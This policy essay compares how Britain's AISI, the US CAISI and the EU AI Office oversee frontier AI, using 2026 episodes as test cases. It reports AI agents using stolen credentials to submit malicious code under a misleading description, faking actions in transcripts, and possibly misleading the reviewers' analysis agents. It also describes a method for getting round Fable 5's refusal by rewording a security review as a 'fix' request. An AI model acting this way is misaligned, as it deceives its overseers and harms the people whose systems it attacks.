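The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a permanent source of outside expertise for the US Commerce Department, in the form of a federally funded research and development centre. A university, nonprofit or company runs such a centre for a government agency under a long-term agreement, as Caltech does with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA.

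Such a laboratory would be free of the federal pay cap, and could let its researchers publish.

Its budget would limit how far it could use its freedom to set pay. A small version, with dozens of researchers and support staff, would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the Federation gives the example of the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and $130 million a year. That is about $186,000 per employee to cover all expenses, which is less than CAISI's top salary. If each employee cost $500,000 and computing cost $30 million, the same budget would support 200 people.

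A new laboratory would also take about 18 months to set up after it was first announced, judging by recent centres. One announced in January 2027 would open around July 2028, and the models will have changed several times by then.

Federal rules require the sponsor to have enough expertise of its own to evaluate the laboratory. The Federation suggests that an expanded CAISI should fill this role. The proposal is therefore a poor substitute for strengthening CAISI, as the bills to raise its funding would do, because a weak CAISI could not set the laboratory's goals well or judge its results. The laboratory might even weaken CAISI at first, since CAISI's own scientists would be among the best candidates for the laboratory's better-paid jobs. Congress could reduce that risk by funding CAISI first and by letting staff move between the two, which the Federation also recommends.

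### New experts or the same ones?

Outside bodies can employ people a government can't. For instance, a nonprofit in San Francisco could sponsor a visa for the Brazilian researcher, and she wouldn't need the years of residence that British clearance requires. One published review can also serve several governments, which would otherwise each need their own staff to investigate the same incident.

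Yet many of these experts come from the same small group. Resolution, for instance, at first moved experts out of AISI, while Paul Christiano left the nonprofit he had founded to join the US institute. Placing a permanent team of six, the size of Apollo's, at each of ten frontier developers would take 60 people, nearly as many as now enforce the whole AI Act at the AI Office.

In the short run, outside evaluators mostly compete with governments for people who already have the skills, though they also make available for public work some people who would otherwise work for a developer. Over several years, they could train new people, as accountancy firms do. That depends on steady funding, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators still need a viable business model.

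### Could AI do the checking?

The Hugging Face review also provides some of the best evidence on how much more a small staff can do with AI tools. Many of its transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Even if they averaged only a million, the 1,300 transcripts would total 1.3 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute, or about 20,000 tokens an hour, would need 65,000 hours to read them all, which is about 36 years of full-time work.

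The three reviewers instead used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues say the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without them. But the agents made mistakes that people would mostly have avoided. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings.

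The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were investigating. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to check, thought the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the plan. About 5% of the attackers had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the reviewers could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

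A regulator could reduce that risk by running an open model on its own computers, or by using another company's model if the developer let a rival's product read its transcripts. Either way, people would still need to check the results, which takes a long time. The AI search found 96 transcripts with faked actions and missed at least one more. If the reviewers had read 100 of the remaining 1,200 or so themselves and found no fakes, they could have said with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that no more than about 36 transcripts with fakes remained. At 50 hours per transcript, that check alone would have taken one person nearly three years.

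AI tools help most where a person can check the answer quickly. The reviewers needed to know when each agent had acted, but the transcripts lacked exact times, so they reconstructed them and tested their method against 20 timestamps that OpenAI had looked up. They also tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders to see whether any agents were missing. Both checks took little human effort and covered the whole dataset. Regulators most need experienced people to judge whether an agent's reasoning was deceptive, because there is no similar shortcut for that.

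The tools also cost money. The review used $400,000 of computing in six days, about as much as two of CAISI's best-paid scientists earn in a year. OpenAI paid for it and raised the speed limit on its models tenfold so that the team could finish. A regulator that wanted to do the same without help from the company under investigation would need a computing budget as well as staff. Twenty-five such investigations would use up CAISI's regular annual budget of $10 million.

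## Is the shortage one of expertise or of legal power?

Better investigations achieve little if nobody has to act on the results. Transformer makes this complaint about CAISI, arguing that it already has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. If that is true, hiring more scientists would not fix the problem.

Four episodes from 2026 can help test the claim, because experts were already present in each. For each episode, the question is whether more knowledge, more access to the model and its developer, or more authority to compel action would have changed the outcome. The three bodies have different combinations of knowledge, access and authority.

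| Body | Expertise | Access | Power of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Over 100 technical staff | Early access by agreement, but not to training details | None |
| CAISI | A few dozen staff, well regarded | By agreement | None, although its parent department can restrict exports |
| AI Office | Probably 19 to 37 technical staff | A legal right since August 2026 | Can demand information, order changes and impose fines |

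### AISI and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public for fear it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely, according to the New York Times report in The Indian Express.

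The EU had a much larger market than Britain and a legal right to access, but it had to wait for Mythos. In June, Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. AISI's expertise probably helped it get access first, but Britain is also a close intelligence partner of the United States, and the EU's AI Office could not yet enforce its legal right.

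AISI's access limited what it could learn. It could measure how well the model attacked computer networks, but without details of the training, it could not have checked the kind of argument that supports much of Anthropic's case on misalignment.

The episode didn't test whether AISI needed authority, because Anthropic had already decided against a public release and the findings gave it no reason to reconsider. A harder case would be one where AISI found a model too dangerous and the developer wanted to release it anyway. No such dispute seems to have become public. Companies do try to fix the flaws AISI reports, but fixing them costs much less than cancelling a release.

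### The halt to CAISI's publications

A body without legal power can still put pressure on a developer by publishing what it finds. Car safety works partly this way. The Associated Press points out that US government researchers analyse crash tests and share the data with the public, although the agency responsible can also set binding standards.

CAISI used to publish its model assessments too. On 1 May 2026, for example, it released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. That month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer.

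Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a 26 June letter to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the two White House officials who later featured in the plan to move CAISI's leaders. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible", and argued that its reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, but he did not demand an explanation (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI in November, and it doesn't appear to have given a public reason.

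An executive order of 2 June told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring advanced models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the results. CAISI has no part in this process, according to the summary of the order in Budd's letter.

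Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But AISI published findings on Mythos Preview within a week while keeping its more sensitive research private, so a government can separate what is safe to publish from what isn't. Secrecy is also harder to justify for alignment tests, because telling users that a model deceives them is more likely to protect them than to help a criminal.

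CAISI had the knowledge to write these reports and enough access to test the models, but it lacked authority over its own findings. More scientists would have produced more reports that the public couldn't read. Officials and developers might still have used those reports, but customers, Congress and other researchers could not have asked why a company had ignored the findings.

### Eighteen days in June

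On 12 June the US Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, forced Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 offline. This was the US government's strongest action against an AI model up to that point. Fable 5 is a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking.

Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* combines reports from several newspapers. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had got round some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. Administration officials said they then spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company was suddenly given 90 minutes to withdraw it and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the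 90-minute ultimatum followed a day of argument.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

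The dispute was over a technical question: whether Amazon had found a serious jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which work only in particular circumstances. Anthropic said the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. It described Amazon's method as narrow and said other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass.

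Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who says she was the only outside expert to read the report behind the order, went further and denied that the testers had found a jailbreak at all. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, they gave the models code with known vulnerabilities and asked for a security review. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix" the code, it did. After several more steps, they had scripts to test the repairs. Moussouris called this standard defensive work. More than a hundred security experts asked Washington to reverse the order.

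A senior administration official, however, said that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used the same method. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it, and the evidence for the suspicion is unknown.

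CAISI was well placed to settle the technical question, but it seems to have been peripheral to the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's capabilities and that his staff seem to have tested it days before the order. The decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including the chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary, David Sacks and several business leaders. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday, after the model had gone offline. CAISI was also peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so hostility to Anthropic can't fully explain its minor role.

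Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

The government therefore had authority, access to the model before release, and employees with the relevant knowledge, but it had no obligation to consult those employees before acting. More experts at CAISI would have made little difference unless the decision-makers had listened to them.

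This conclusion depends heavily on Transformer's reporting, because nobody outside government knows what CAISI found. CAISI's tests might have supported the order, in which case its experts either had more influence than it seems or at least agreed with the people who had it. The public can't check, because the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing only days earlier.

The order also shows how one government's power can cut off another's access. Its wording covered every foreign national, which would include AISI's non-American testers and the AI Office's staff. Since August, the EU has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation. If Washington repeated the order, an American developer might be unable to comply with both the order and an EU demand for access.

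### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within about three weeks of receiving them. Mätzler dates the Office's first requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August.

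One set of questions, sent to developers of the most advanced models, covered how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models already on the market. Another set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks.

Press reports were probably right to treat the August requests as binding, even though each was titled "Simple request for information". Under the part of the AI Act that covers finished AI systems, companies don't have to answer a simple request, though they can be fined if they answer and mislead the Commission. But these requests went to providers of general-purpose models, who fall under Article 91, and WSGR Data Advisor warns that ignoring an Article 91 request can lead to enforcement and fines.

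The companies replied, and on 9 November, 11 weeks after the first requests, ECO reported that the office was still analysing their answers. By then the office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Both companies had filed the incident reports that the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture.

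There is no sign that the office had gone beyond asking questions by early December. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said in October that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, but a month later Virkkunen described investigations as something the EU could still open. On 2 December, the Act's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect. The Commission sent app stores and other platforms questions about such apps that day, but did so under the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

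The office also has a legal right to examine models itself, which would give it better evidence than a questionnaire. But etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was still building the secure environments in which to run them, so it could not yet fully exercise that right on its own premises. It was discussing the environments with Anthropic and OpenAI.

A lack of expertise, in the practical sense of staff and equipment, therefore seems to limit the AI Office most. Timidity is a less convincing explanation, because the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million in July under the Digital Markets Act. But four months is a short time for any regulator. Regulators normally ask questions before opening an investigation, and a better-staffed office might have done the same. Doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing could also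 slow the office down.

### The case for power first

CAISI is the best evidence for putting legal power ahead of expertise. Nobody in the US government or at a frontier developer has a legal duty to act on its findings, so its well-regarded staff and pre-release testing gave it little influence over what happened in June. AISI has many more staff but is in the same legal position. It has done better because developers and ministers want its help, but it lost access to Mythos 5.1 in September even though its staff were as skilled as before.

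Legal power also helps regulators get information. OpenAI and Anthropic must report serious incidents to the AI Office whether or not they think its staff would understand them. The reports were incomplete, but the office could ask follow-up questions, backed by fines. AISI and CAISI can also ask such questions, but companies can decline to answer.

In its response to the June order, Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe deployments, provided that the process was set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Its support is more notable because it had just lost its newest product to such a power, though a developer may also prefer predictable rules to sudden orders from a hostile administration.

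Those who want legal power to come before expertise still have to specify which powers. For example, the draft Great American AI Act would create a market for expertise by requiring frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor, and it would give auditors a right of access. But developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

### The case for expertise first

An overseer that has power but lacks understanding can make things worse. In the earlier formula, *d* measures how much more likely the overseer is to reject poor work than good work, so *d* is negative if good work is rejected more often. Suppose the overseer blocks 30% of models from careful developers and 20% from careless ones. Then *d* is −0.1, and if a block costs €100 million, careful work leaves the developer €10 million worse off on average, not counting the cost of the work itself. Making the penalty ten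 times larger raises that loss to €100 million.

The June order may have been a mistake of this kind. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model already deployed. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the government blocked the better-protected model and left available others that could do the same thing. One decision isn't enough to establish that *d* was negative. Officials could also reply that Fable was built on an unusually capable model, so any gap in its safeguards deserved a stronger response.

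At least one critic of the order accepts the power behind it. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the supposed jailbreak was not one. Yet he argues that the White House must be able to demand that a company take down such a model if it has a good reason, and that it deserves some deference in an emergency. He also thinks Anthropic should have complied when officials first asked. He objects that the government had no good technical reason for the order, which competent advisers could have told it.

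Regulators can also leave their legal powers unused. The AI Office has had the strongest powers of the three bodies since August and, as far as the public record shows, has used them only to ask questions. Stronger powers would not help it analyse the answers faster.

The United States already had legal power to act, but the rules it relied on are crude. Lutnick needed no new AI law to take a model offline, because he could use export rules written for other technologies. Those rules let him decide which foreigners could use Fable, which is an odd way to deal with weak safeguards, since Americans can misuse a model too. A law written with technical advice could let officials demand a specific repair or restrict only the dangerous uses.

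### Does one attract the other?

Perhaps a government doesn't have to choose between expertise and legal power, because each tends to lead to the other. On this view, legislators are more willing to grant powers to a body that has shown it can use them. AISI began as a small research team with no statutory powers. Its work gained it access to unreleased models and partnerships with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and in October 2026 ministers proposed a power to inspect AI companies.

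Parliament and the Council gave the AI Office duties and powers before it had the staff to carry them out, and the Commission then began recruiting. Legal power can also attract specialists directly, since someone who wants to change how companies behave may prefer to join a regulator rather than an advisory body.

CAISI shows that expertise does not always attract power. Its staff earned a good reputation, but the executive order gave the classified testing to other agencies, and the White House took control of what CAISI published. Expertise seems to attract power only when the government trusts its experts or wants to hear their views. Experts may still gain power in the United States after a shock. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that Congress tends to act in short bursts and that the chaotic response to Mythos had increased interest in a more consistent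 system.

Attracting specialists also takes time. The AI Office received its enforcement powers two years after the AI Act became law, and its new specialists will arrive some time after that. A government that builds up either expertise or legal power and waits for the other to follow could spend several generations of models with a regulator that understands problems it can't act on, or has powers it can't use well.

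### What would be a better test?

CAISI shows that an agency with capable staff can still lack influence, and the June order shows that the power to stop a model does not guarantee a sound decision. The four episodes can't show how much oversight would improve if AISI gained a right of access or the AI Office hired ten more engineers.

None of the three bodies had plenty of expertise, access and power at once, so the cases include no example of the combination that most reformers want. The cases also differ in many ways besides staff and law. Two of them involve the same administration in the same month, so they are hardly independent evidence. All three attracted press attention, so a quiet success, such as a developer delaying a model after a private warning from CAISI, would not appear among them.

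Britain and the EU may soon provide better evidence. If Parliament passes the proposed inspection power, AISI will gain legal power while its staff stays roughly the same. Researchers could compare how often it gets the models and training information it asks for, and how often developers make the changes it recommends, before and after the law passes. In Brussels, the staff will grow under much the same law if the 2027 posts aren't cut from the budget. Researchers could track how long the office takes to analyse replies, how many models it tests itself, and whether courts uphold its orders when they are challenged.
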